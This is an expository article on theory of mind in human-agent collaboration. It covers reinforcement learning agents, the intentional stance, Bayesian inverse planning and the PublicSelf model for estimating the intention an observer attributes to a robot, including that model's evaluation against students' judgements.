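# Theory of mind in human-agent collaboration: how reinforcement learning agents can model what people read into their actions

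## How people read goals into an agent's behaviour

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. In human-agent collaboration, people apply this ability to the robot or software agent they are working with on a shared task. Someone who sees a delivery robot turn into a corridor infers where it is going, and steps aside, holds a door or calls out a correction based on that inference, which may be wrong. Research in this field studies how people make such inferences, and how an artificial agent can estimate them and take them into account when it interprets speech, chooses its movements or learns from a teacher.

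Much of the work is about agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The goals of these agents are harder for people to infer, because nobody wrote them down in a form that a colleague could look up.

### What a reinforcement learning agent contains

At each step in reinforcement learning, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. For a delivery robot, the state might be the positions of the robot, the parcels and the people in the building. The actions might be turning and moving forward, and the reward might be 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, the learned rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the agent samples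 from these probabilities, it can take different actions in the same state (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted sum of rewards, which *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel that arrives at step 10 adds about 0.90 to the sum, and one that arrives at step 50 adds about 0.61. An agent that maximises this sum will therefore tend to take short routes, even though no one programmed it to hurry.

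Real agents rarely have access to the full state. A robot's camera, for example, can't see round a corner. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *partial observation* as the case where the policy receives only some of the information in the state. Better designs give the policy the whole history of observations and actions, from which it can estimate the missing information. The person beside the robot also has a partial view, usually a different one. This difference in what the two can see or know is called *information asymmetry*.

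Reinforcement learning does not require the trained agent to have a component that represents its goal. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and what remains after training is the policy, typically a neural network whose weights jointly turn observations into action probabilities. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* that such an agent has no explicit representation of its goals, plans, beliefs or intentions. Neither a bystander nor the agent's own software can therefore check a guess about the agent's intention against an explicit representation of it.

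Knowing an agent's reward function is not enough to tell which goal it has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on one goal object affects the value of others, for policies with a simple linear preference function. The value of the other objects also rises, in line with their similarity to the goal object, and the network's architecture determines what counts as similar. A robot rewarded for fetching red boxes could end up heading for red bins.

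Researchers can learn more about an agent when they can inspect its network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) treats neural policies as too complex to interpret directly and fits simpler programs that imitate them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports work with probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered representations relevant to planning, most of which emerged at the start of training. So a network may well contain something like a plan that no one can see at a glance, but people who work alongside a robot have no probes and must judge it by how it moves.

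### Theory of mind and the intentional stance

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a "theory" because mental states are inferred rather than observed directly, and can be used to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. They held each film on its last five seconds and offered Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the person had to take cement blocks off a box.

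Every object appeared in every scene, so Sarah could not have succeeded by matching objects. Premack and Woodruff conceded that the experiment could not rule out other explanations, because Sarah might have recognised familiar sequences of events or chosen what she would have done herself. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of further experiments in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* and concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but that there was not yet any evidence that they understand false beliefs. Understanding false beliefs matters most for human-agent collaboration, because a person and a robot seldom see the same things and the person can easily be wrong about what the robot is doing.

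A theory of how people predict machines can leave open whether machines have mental states. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its moves from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but neither method is workable in practice for a good chess computer. So the player asks which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the computer has. This is the *intentional stance*: the player ascribes beliefs and goals to the system, assumes that it is rational, and works out what it will do. Dennett argues that the player need not suppose the computer really has beliefs, because ascribing them is worthwhile if it predicts moves when no other method is manageable. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the same definition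 of an intentional system to anything that this strategy predicts, "whatever its innards".

People who work with a neural policy are in the chess player's position, since its weights don't help them predict its next turn. The intentional stance can mislead them, however. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people first revise what they suppose the other party knows or wants, and only later doubt its rationality. A person who sees a robot take a strange turn is therefore likely to assume it has a reason, such as avoiding an obstacle or heading somewhere else, when the real explanation may be a badly trained policy.

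### What makes a moving thing look purposeful

People read goals into the movements of even simple shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduates to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, and 19 of them told a connected story, often of two men fighting over a woman.

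Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, so this group's answers can't show how spontaneously people do so. They do show how much people agree, since 35 of the 36 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. When a third group watched the film backwards, nearly everyone still saw human actions, but their stories varied widely. The pattern of movement therefore affected what people attributed to the shapes, and some patterns led to much more agreement than others.

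Later experiments narrowed down the features responsible. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022) lists four from this literature. People take the intentional stance even towards geometrical figures that appear directed at a goal, appear rational, move under their own power, or seem to break Newton's laws. The last of these covers movements such as a sudden start from rest, which would need a hidden source of energy. Resemblance to a human also helps, but it isn't necessary.

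An action is rational in this setting if it is efficient given the obstacles, and infants already respond to this kind of rationality. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995) reports that one-year-olds identify an agent's goal by noticing that its movements lead to the same end, and judge whether its actions are a rational means to that end. In related experiments with nine-month-olds, a small circle repeatedly reached a large one by jumping over a barrier. After the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer at the old jump than at a new, straight path, which suggests that the unnecessary detour surprised them. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) concludes from such results that infants may first see actions as aimed at outcomes, and only later explain them by what someone wants or believes. If so, people can see a goal in a moving object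 without crediting it with a mind, and adults who say that a robot "wants" to reach the lift may mean only that its movements are aimed there, or may be attributing a desire to it.

A robot that learned by reinforcement learning has most of these features. It moves by itself, rewards push it towards particular outcomes, and discounting or a per-step penalty pushes it towards efficient routes. Fukuchi and colleagues infer from this that people will tend to take the intentional stance towards such agents, and warn that false inferences from behaviour could make collaboration fail or even cause serious accidents.

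### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking, and Ana reaches towards the shelf that holds the salt and pepper. Ben thinks she wants the salt. This is a *first-order* inference, which is about what another party believes or wants. Ana notices Ben looking at the salt cellar and realises he thinks she wants it. This is a *second-order* inference, which is about what another party thinks she believes or wants. When Ben says "it's empty", Ana understands that he means the salt, although she wanted the pepper.

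In this field, Ana is called the *actor*, whose behaviour Ben, the *observer*, is watching. The *attributed intention* is what the observer believes the actor intends, whether or not the actor does, and here its object is the salt. Ana could not have understood Ben's remark by considering only her own intention. Such beliefs can be nested further, as when Ben realises that Ana knows what he thinks she wants, but Premack and Woodruff write that people become uncomfortable at about four steps.

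*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts the models that software has of its users by how much they assume. The simplest prescribe fixed behaviour or learn a profile of the user's preferences. More demanding models treat the user as someone who plans, and the most demanding assume that the user plans with a model of the system, which is itself adapting. An experiment tested whether this last assumption helps. Ten people played a variant of Twenty Questions in which a program had to find a secret word by asking whether other words were relevant to it. One version of the program took each yes or no as a plain report of relevance. The other assumed that the player anticipated its next question and chose answers to steer it. Players did noticeably better with the second version, and the gap became statistically significant after 12 questions.

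This study is a proof of concept, since it involved ten people and one word game. Still, the players had been told to help the program, as a good colleague would, and a program that ignored their strategy wasted part of their help. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys the field and cites other researchers who likewise argue that one-way models, such as a person's picture of an AI agent, are not enough and that machines need at least second-order models.

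### Bayesian theory of mind

To estimate what an observer thinks, an agent needs a model of how observers draw conclusions. The usual choice is *Bayesian theory of mind*, which Cuzzolin still describes as the mainstream approach to uncertainty in this area. It models an observer who infers probable goals and beliefs from actions. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) calls this inverse planning because it reverses the planner's path from a goal to the actions that serve it.

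For a single action $a$ and a set of possible goals $g$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The *prior* $P(g)$ is the probability the observer assigns to goal $g$ before seeing anything. The *likelihood* $P(a \mid g)$ is how probable action $a$ would be if the actor had that goal. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all goals add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the probability the observer assigns to the goal after seeing the action.

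Take a robot at a junction, bound for either the kitchen or the storeroom, with each equally likely at first. It turns left. A robot heading for the kitchen would turn left with probability 0.8; one heading for the storeroom would do so with probability 0.3, because a longer route also leads there. The posterior for the kitchen is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

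A second action with the same two likelihoods would raise the figure to 0.88. The result also depends on the prior. An observer who initially gave the kitchen only a 0.2 chance would reach 0.40 after the first turn and would still think the storeroom more likely. Two people watching the same robot can therefore reasonably disagree about where it is going.

The full model, from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, adds what the actor sees and believes. Their standard example is a hungry student who leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The object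 of the inferred desire never appears in the scene. The model reaches the same verdict by multiplying four terms:

- the prior over the student's initial beliefs, the student's desires and the situation;
- the probability of what the student sees, given the situation and the line of sight;
- the probability of the student's new belief, given the old one and what the student saw;
- the probability of the action, given the new belief and the desires.

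Baker and colleagues compared the model's output with 16 people's average judgements of the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, participants could not see where three food carts stood and had to infer their positions from the path of someone looking for a favourite. The researchers also ran three rival models on the same material. The correlations between predictions and human judgements were as follows:

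| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the true state of the world | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Actor's movements cost nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The rule that used only movement cues did as well on beliefs as the full model, so the belief results alone give no reason to think that observers reason about minds. The evidence that they do comes from the results for desires and hidden carts, where the cue rule did much worse than the full model, even with 48 adjustable weights for the carts. The model that assumed an all-knowing actor also failed, which matters for agents that work with people. An agent will get the beliefs that observers attribute to it wrong if its model of them ignores what it could and could not see. As Baker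 and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show that people carry out the calculation in their heads. Their theory describes which conclusions people reach and leaves open how they reach them.

### The assumption of approximate rationality

Everything in the calculation depends on the likelihoods, and the observer gets those by assuming that the actor is *approximately rational*: that it uses efficient means to its ends, given what it believes, with occasional lapses. Baker and colleagues express the lapses with a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected utility $U$:

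$$P(a \mid g) \propto e^{\beta\, U(a,\, g)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the actor picks the better option. Their best fit to the judgements about food trucks was 2.5. At that value, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 at the junction mean that turning left is better than turning right by about 0.55 units of utility for a robot going to the kitchen, and worse by about 0.34 for one going to the storeroom. If the observer thought the robot was far more reliable, with $\beta = 10$, the same left turn would give the kitchen a posterior probability of 0.97. If the observer thought the robot moved at random, with $\beta = 0$, that probability would stay at 0.5.

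People's confidence in the goal they infer therefore depends on how competent they think the agent is, and they can easily misjudge a learning agent's competence. A half-trained policy produces movements that serve no goal. A well-trained one can look irrational, or seem to be rationally pursuing a different goal, to a person who cannot see what its sensors register. If the robot turns away from the lift because its camera shows a queue, an observer who cannot see the queue will conclude that it was never going upstairs, which is sound reasoning from a mistaken idea of what the robot could see.

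There is least evidence about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenarios for their first experiment and left five out of the analysis because no rational actor would have behaved that way. That was reasonable for a study of how people understand sensible behaviour, but the high correlations are therefore not evidence of what people infer from the mistakes of an agent in training. If Dennett is right about the order in which people revise their assumptions, they will often infer more from those mistakes than they should.

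An agent can use an estimate of the attributed intention for three tasks. The first is understanding what a person says to it, as Ana did with Ben's remark about the salt. The PublicSelf model, which Fukuchi and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the attributed intention for this purpose. The second is acting so that the person understands the agent, for instance through *legible behaviour*, which lets an observer infer the actor's true goal quickly and correctly. The third is correcting a belief that the person already has. For example, a teacher who thinks that a robot has mastered doorways will stop demonstrating them. The robot then has to infer this belief from the lack of demonstrations and do something that changes the teacher's mind.

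## The PublicSelf model: estimating the intention an onlooker attributes to the agent

Fukuchi et al. open their 2018 paper on the PublicSelf model with a scene in which a robot has an apple and its human colleague has an apple and a pear. The robot moves towards the back of the room, and the colleague says, "Hey, you can get this." The paper points out that a person in the robot's place would take "this" to mean the pear. The colleague saw the robot leave, assumed it was going to get a pear and no longer wanted an apple, and offered it the pear that was already there.

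The robot may have had no such plan. Perhaps it was going to recharge, or its policy contains nothing that a person would call a plan. The colleague still means the pear, and the robot may not be able to work that out from its own goals.

### The argument for estimating the attributed intention

Fukuchi and colleagues' case for building a model of the colleague's inference has four steps:

1. People word their remarks to an agent according to the intention they attribute to it.
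2. An agent that does not know the attributed intention cannot tell what some of these remarks refer to.
3. The attributed intention may differ from the agent's real one.
4. The agent therefore has to estimate the attributed intention.

They write this in belief-desire-intention logic, a notation for statements about what agents believe, want and intend. Intending and wanting are different things here. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the definition of intention that Cohen and Levesque proposed in 1990, "choice with commitment", and notes that people sometimes intend to do things they don't want to do, such as exercise. To understand the colleague, the robot needs a belief of the form

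$$(\text{BEL } actor\ (\text{BEL } observer\ (\text{INTEND } actor\ \iota)))$$

This means that the actor believes that the observer believes that the actor intends $\iota$. The robot also needs an assumption about the colleague's motives. If the colleague wants to help, the robot should look for the reading of "this" that would help someone who intends $\iota$. If the colleague thinks the robot wants a pear, for example, that reading is the pear. If the colleague wants to get in the way, the robot should look for the reading that would hinder $\iota$, so it needs to know $\iota$ in either case.

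The evidence that people word their remarks this way is indirect. Fukuchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ono, Imai and Nakatsu (2000), in which people made sense of a robot's unclear utterance by considering the intention they attributed to it, but the argument is about people speaking to a robot, not listening to one. Chapman (1990), in *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, studied speakers, transcribing about an hour of talk, some three hundred utterances, between people playing video games together. Their remarks averaged about five words and relied heavily on what the other player was doing. For example, one player says "Turn left!" when turning at once would run the other into a wall, and the other waits for the next junction. Because these players were talking to other people, extending the evidence to robots depends on the tendency to treat purposeful machines as if they had intentions.

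Philosophers of language offer some support for the claim that a listener can't resolve such remarks from the words alone. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports a common view, defended by David Kaplan, that the speaker's intention fixes what a word like "this" refers to. Jeffrey King adds that the speaker must also coordinate with the audience. On either view, the robot must work out which fruit the colleague means, but the attributed intention is only one clue. If the colleague holds out the pear, the robot can look at their hand. Even without a gesture, the crude rule that people offer you what you lack would pick the pear, because the robot already has an apple. The claim is therefore safest for remarks that gestures and simple rules can't resolve.

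The scene also leaves out the case where second-order inference matters most. If the robot was going to get a pear, it could understand the offer from its own goal. It needs to model the colleague's inference only when the colleague has misread its intention or when the robot has no explicit goal.

### Asking, and displaying a goal

One objection is that the robot could just ask, "Do you mean the pear?" People do this all the time, and a question is easier to build than a model of someone's beliefs. Chapman found almost no such negotiation in the recordings, probably because by the time two players had settled what an instruction meant, it would have been too late to follow it. A robot in a kitchen has more time than a player being attacked by monsters, so the objection is stronger for the robot.

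Asking still requires inference, however. The agent has to notice that a remark is ambiguous before it can ask about it, and the answer may also depend on an attributed intention ("the one you were going to get"). In Meaningness' *instructed activity*, a later web essay by Chapman, two women are watching television when the oven timer goes off. Helen asks Claire to switch "that" off, and Claire asks where it is. Claire must know where the television is, so Helen realises that Claire is asking about the oven and explains that she meant the television. Claire's question resolved the ambiguity only because Helen could work out what Claire had taken her to mean.

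A robot could also act on its best guess and let people correct it. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots, describes one called ARMAR-6 that learns from people's corrections and reuses them for similar requests, so it needs fewer corrections later. This approach is better suited to recurring mistakes that do little harm than to wrong guesses that make the robot drop something or drive into someone's path.

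A stronger objection is that the robot could display its goal, so that nobody has to guess. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that writes down its understanding of the task and lets people inspect the objects and places it has selected. A colleague who saw "going to the charger" on such a display would not have offered a pear. But a display helps only the people who look at it. That robot also has an explicit goal to show because it derives one from a person's instruction before it plans, whereas an agent that has only a neural policy has nothing comparable to display.

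Fukuchi and colleagues could have labelled the agent in their own experiment with its goal, because they trained one policy to go to apples and another to go to pears. The argument would be stronger for an agent whose goal even its designers could not name.

So "has to" is too strong in the conclusion. An agent that can easily ask, or can show its goal to everyone present, may not need to estimate the attributed intention. The estimate is useful when time is short, when the policy has no readable goal, or when people speak before looking at the display.

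### Sonja and the assumption of shared knowledge

Programs had dealt with remarks of this kind long before 2018. Chapman built Sonja, which takes typed advice from a person watching the screen as it plays Amazon, a video game in which the player steers a warrior through a dungeon. In one example, the advisor types "Go in and get the amulet" when the room ahead contains two. Sonja chooses the lower one, fights its way past a ghost and a demon, goes through the door and turns downwards. The advisor, who meant the upper amulet, sees the mistake only at that point and types "No, the other one!" Sonja then looks for another object that fits "the amulet" and heads for it.

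Each instruction switches on a memory slot, which stays on until Sonja has carried out the instruction or rejected it. "No, the other one" makes Sonja look again for everything that its current instructions mention. For example, it looks for a different demon if it is carrying out "Get the demon", or for different stairs if it is carrying out "Head down those stairs". When a reference is completely ambiguous, Sonja chooses arbitrarily instead of asking.

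Fukuchi and colleagues point out that this design assumes both the observer and the actor know what the actor is going to do. Chapman explains in the thesis that a player can make sense of "No!" only by imagining what the advisor thinks she is doing, and that the advisor has to count on her imagining it. Sonja nevertheless does not reason about the advisor's beliefs, "because they are almost all shared". Both parties look at the same screen. Chapman also modelled Sonja's visual system on human vision and made Sonja good enough at the game that the ghost it finds most urgent will usually be the one the advisor means. Chapman argues that explicit beliefs about beliefs would require more representations than there is time to reason with.

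This is a good argument for Amazon, but it also implies that the method should fail when the advisor is wrong about what Sonja is doing. Suppose Sonja is heading for some stairs and passes close to an amulet. The advisor thinks Sonja is going for the amulet and types "No, the other one", meaning a better amulet further on. Sonja would look for different stairs. Chapman concedes that it is easy to find situations in which people do reason about differences in belief, and leaves them for future research. The recordings provide slight evidence of this too. They include only three examples of players repairing a misunderstanding, and two come from a short stretch in which an expert is instructing a complete novice who has not yet worked out what the icons mean.

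Unlike two players at one screen, a person and a robot in the same room see different parts of it, and the person has no access to what the robot's policy has learned. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore drop the assumptions that the person sees what the robot sees and knows what its policy has learned.

### Four intentions

Without those assumptions, "the agent's intention" could mean four different things. Fukuchi and colleagues give each its own symbol:

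| Symbol | Meaning | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| $\iota^*$ | The intention the actor really acts on, if it has one | The actor, but not in a readable form |
| $\iota^0$ | The intention the actor infers by examining itself | The actor |
| $\iota^1$ | The intention the observer attributes to the actor | The observer |
| $\iota^2$ | The actor's estimate of the intention the observer attributes to it | The actor |

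The robot's actual intention $\iota^*$ is to recharge, but the intention its colleague attributes to it, $\iota^1$, is to get a pear. If the robot models both itself and its colleague correctly, $\iota^0$ will be to recharge and $\iota^2$ will be to get a pear. In Sonja's world all four intentions are the same, so one symbol is enough.

The robot uses $\iota^2$ to interpret the remark, since someone who thinks it wants a pear and says "this" probably means the pear. It then compares $\iota^2$ with $\iota^0$ to decide what to do. If they match, the colleague is trying to help with something the robot is really doing, and the robot should probably accept. If they differ, the colleague is trying to help with a goal the robot doesn't have, and the robot can decline and carry on to the charger. Both values are estimates, because the robot has no direct access to its real intention or to the one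 the colleague attributes to it.

The comparison is a rule of thumb and can mislead the robot. A colleague who wrongly thinks the robot is after a pear may shout that the floor is wet, which the robot should still heed, while a colleague who has understood the robot perfectly may give it bad directions. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of both estimates. A robot that is wrong about its own goal may reject good advice because the advice seems to be about something else.

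Fukuchi and colleagues connect the two estimates to a distinction in psychology between *private self-awareness*, which is attention to one's own thoughts and feelings, and *public self-awareness*, which is attention to how one appears to others. Inferring $\iota^0$ corresponds to private self-awareness and inferring $\iota^2$ to public self-awareness, which gives PublicSelf its name. The terms refer here only to the two calculations, and the argument does not require the agent to be conscious.

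Fukuchi and colleagues built only the public calculation. Fukuchi (福地, 2023) discusses the private one in a doctoral thesis, *AIエージェントの挙動に関する共通認識の構築に向けた人とのコミュニケーションモデルの研究*. An agent can read $\iota^0$ directly if its decision-making model contains an explicit goal variable, but if the model is a black box, the agent has to infer $\iota^0$ afterwards from its own decisions, much as an outsider would.

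### How the model estimates what the observer thinks

PublicSelf extends the Bayesian theory of mind of Baker and colleagues, in which an observer infers an actor's desires and beliefs from its movements. In the version that Fukuchi and colleagues start from, the observer can see the whole scene, including the actor. PublicSelf makes this inference from the actor's side. The actor has to use only its own observations and actions to infer what the observer sees, what the observer thinks the actor sees, and what the observer will conclude.

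The model is a *Bayesian network*, a set of uncertain quantities in which each depends directly on only a few others. The probability of any complete combination is then a product of simple terms. At time $t$, let $s_t$ be the true state of the world, $o_t$ what the actor observes and $a_t$ what it does. A superscript 1 marks the actor's inference about the observer's own point of view, and a superscript 2 marks what the actor thinks the observer attributes to it. The actor wants the probability of the belief $b^2$, the desire $r^2$ and the intention $\iota^2$ that the observer attributes to it:

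$$
\begin{aligned}
P(b^2_t, r^2_t, \iota^2_t \mid o_{:t}, a_{:t}) \propto \sum\; & P(o_t \mid s_t)\; P(o^1_t \mid s_t)\; P(o^2_t \mid o^1_t)\; P(b^2_t \mid o^2_t, b^2_{t-1}) \\
& \times P(a_t \mid b^2_t, \iota^2_t)\; P(\iota^2_t \mid b^2_t, r^2_{t-1}, \iota^2_{t-1})\; P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
& \times P(b^2_{t-1}, r^2_{t-1}, \iota^2_{t-1} \mid o_{:t-1}, a_{:t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The sum runs over everything the actor can't observe, such as the true state. The terms correspond to these steps:

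1. The actor gives more weight to the states of the world that fit what it sees, $P(o_t \mid s_t)$.
2. For each such state, it works out what the observer would see from where the observer is standing, $P(o^1_t \mid s_t)$.
3. From that limited view, it works out what the observer would suppose the actor can see, $P(o^2_t \mid o^1_t)$.
4. It updates the belief that the observer ascribes to it, $P(b^2_t \mid o^2_t, b^2_{t-1})$.
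5. It asks how likely its latest action would be for an agent with that ascribed belief and a given intention, $P(a_t \mid b^2_t, \iota^2_t)$.
6. It checks how well that intention fits the ascribed belief, the ascribed desire and the previous intention, $P(\iota^2_t \mid b^2_t, r^2_{t-1}, \iota^2_{t-1})$.
7. It allows for how the world has changed since the last step, $P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and multiplies by its previous estimate.

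An example with invented numbers shows how the observer's limited view affects the estimate. Suppose an agent moves straight towards an apple that the observer can see. An agent that wanted apples would make this move with probability 0.6, and one that wanted pears with probability 0.2. Starting from even odds, the observer should assign the apple a probability of $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$, rising to 0.90 after a second such move. If the apple is outside the observer's view, the agent could, as far as the observer knows, be heading for an apple or a pear. The move is then equally likely under both intentions, and the estimate stays at 0.5 however far the agent goes. A model that ignored the observer's viewpoint would still give 0.90 after two moves, and the agent would assume that the observer understood its intention.

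In a 2022 paper on motion that conveys a goal, Fukuchi and colleagues add a step in which the observer's view first updates the observer's own belief about the world. The model then derives the ascribed observation, which is what the observer supposes the actor sees, from this belief. The observer can therefore take into account an apple seen earlier, whereas the 2018 equation uses only the observer's view at that moment.

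### What the 2018 version simplified

Fukuchi and colleagues tested the model on a simulated field that always contained the agent, two apples and two pears, with the fruit placed at random. The agent saw the field through a forward-facing camera and could move forward, move backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The observer had a fixed view of the middle of the field, and the agent knew exactly what that view covered. This last assumption makes the problem much easier, because a real colleague's view changes as they turn and walk around.

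There were only two possible desires. The desire for apples gave a reward of 1.5 for touching an apple, −1.5 for touching a pear and −0.002 at every other step, and the desire for pears swapped the fruits. Each desire led with certainty to the matching intention, so the model had to estimate only one probability, that the intention was apples rather than pears.

Positions on a real field vary continuously, so the sum in the equation would have infinitely many terms. The researchers therefore divided the field into a grid of 7 rows and 25 columns, which still leaves 226,517,550 ways of placing two apples and two pears. The ascribed belief starts out uniform over all of these arrangements, and the model rules out any that contradict something both the actor and the observer can see. Each arrangement is either ruled out or stays as likely as the others that remain. The 2018 version can't make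 some of the subtler inferences that people can. For example, if an agent passes an apple, disappears off the right side of the view and then comes back, people can conclude that there was no pear over there.

Scoring the actions was harder because $P(a_t \mid b^2_t, \iota^2_t)$ depends on what the agent would do if the fruit were somewhere else. The agent's own policy takes camera images as input, and the researchers had no easy way to run it on imagined worlds, so they trained a second policy, $\pi_{meta}$, with the same deep reinforcement learning method, A3C. This policy takes the agent's speed and the relative positions of the fruit as a list of numbers, and it represents the observer's idea of how a sensible agent would move. It was trained without data from human observers, so PublicSelf can match people's judgements only to the extent that people expect the agent to move as the trained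 network does.

### Students judge the same movements

To check the estimates against people's judgements, Fukuchi and colleagues showed six episodes to 11 undergraduate and graduate students. The students watched each episode frame by frame from the observer's viewpoint, and at every frame they used a slider to rate how likely it was that the agent was after an apple rather than a pear. Beforehand, the experimenter showed them the whole field and explained what the observer and the agent could see. They were also told that the agent always wanted one of the two fruits, that it did not know at the start where the fruits were, and that all starting positions were random and unrelated to its intention.

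Two students ignored that last instruction and rated an apple as more likely when the agent started in front of one. The researchers excluded them because the model deals only with what people infer from actions. That was fair within the experiment, but people at work get no such instruction, and someone who finds a robot parked beside the apples will probably draw the same conclusion. The published correlations leave out this source of disagreement.

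In the two *simple* episodes, the agent soon saw its target and went straight to it. The model's estimates correlated at 0.90 with the judgements of the remaining nine students. In one episode the agent turned for a while and then drove towards an apple, and the model's probability for "apple" rose as soon as the agent began to move forward.

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about second-order inference. An agent that assumed, as Sonja does, that the observer already knew its goal would also have been right by the end of a simple episode, because by then the goal was obvious. The figure also pools many answers from the same nine people about only two episodes. Unlike Baker and colleagues, Fukuchi and colleagues did not run rival models, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.90 depends on modelling the observer's view.

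The two *blind* episodes, in which the agent headed for a fruit that the observer could not see, are a better test of that. In one, the agent saw an apple and two pears at the lower right of the field and went to the apple, out of the observer's sight. The model's estimate stayed at even odds throughout, although the agent went straight to its target. According to 福地, six of the nine students also stayed at even odds. An agent that assumed the observer knew what it knew would have misjudged what those six students thought.

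In the two *misleading* episodes, the agent first approached one fruit and then turned away, usually when it was still searching for its target. The correlation fell to 0.46, so a straight-line fit to the model's estimates would account for about 21% of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 81% in the simple episodes.

### Why the estimates failed

The three students who did not stay at even odds in the blind episode leaned towards the pear. They knew that the field held two apples and two pears, and they could see one apple in the middle. That left one apple and two pears out of sight, so the agent was more likely to be heading for a pear. The probability was two thirds if each of the three was equally likely to be the target. Their reasoning was sound, although the agent was going to the apple.

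Fukuchi and colleagues write that the agent could not have inferred this line of thought, because it had never seen the apple in the middle. They call such cases insoluble, which seems too pessimistic. The agent had seen one apple and two pears on the right and knew there were two apples in all, so it could have worked out that the other apple was somewhere else, possibly in the observer's view. It could not have been sure, but a model that kept track of the possibility could have moved its estimate a little towards the pear. The 2018 version could not do this because its beliefs were all-or-nothing.

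In the misleading episodes, the students changed their minds about what the agent knew. Some gasped when it changed direction, and said afterwards that it seemed to have overlooked the pear or lost sight of it. The model could not reproduce this change of mind because, once a fruit came into shared view, it treated the agent's knowledge of that fruit as practically certain and discarded every alternative. 福地 explains that the model had no way to bring a discarded alternative back.

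Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent that wants a pear and has seen one turns away from it with probability 0.05. An agent that wants an apple, or that wants a pear but hasn't noticed this one, turns away with probability 0.5. After seeing the agent turn away, an observer who is certain that it saw the pear should put the probability that it wants an apple at 0.91. An observer who allows a 30% chance that the agent missed the pear should put it at 0.73. Something like this happened in the episode where the agent twice moved towards a pear and twice turned away. The model assigned a probability close to 1 to the agent wanting an apple, but the students were less certain. The full equation includes probabilistic beliefs, so this failure counts against the simplified version and perhaps not against PublicSelf itself. Fukuchi and colleagues suggest that probabilistic beliefs could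 narrow the gap, but they did not rerun the comparison to test this.

The students may also have doubted that the agent had a goal. In both misleading episodes, it stood still much more often than in the simple ones, or kept turning back and forth. This happened because the policy's action probabilities even out when no target is in view. In a questionnaire, some students said this behavior made them uneasy and that they found it hard to choose between apple and pear.

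An answer of 50% could then mean either that both fruits are equally likely or that neither describes what the agent is doing, and the slider gave the students no way to indicate which. A third option for "no goal", or a separate confidence rating, would have distinguished these meanings. Some of the disagreement in the misleading episodes may therefore come from the answer scale rather than the model's inferences. These explanations of the gap are plausible but untested, since they rest on what a few students said afterwards.

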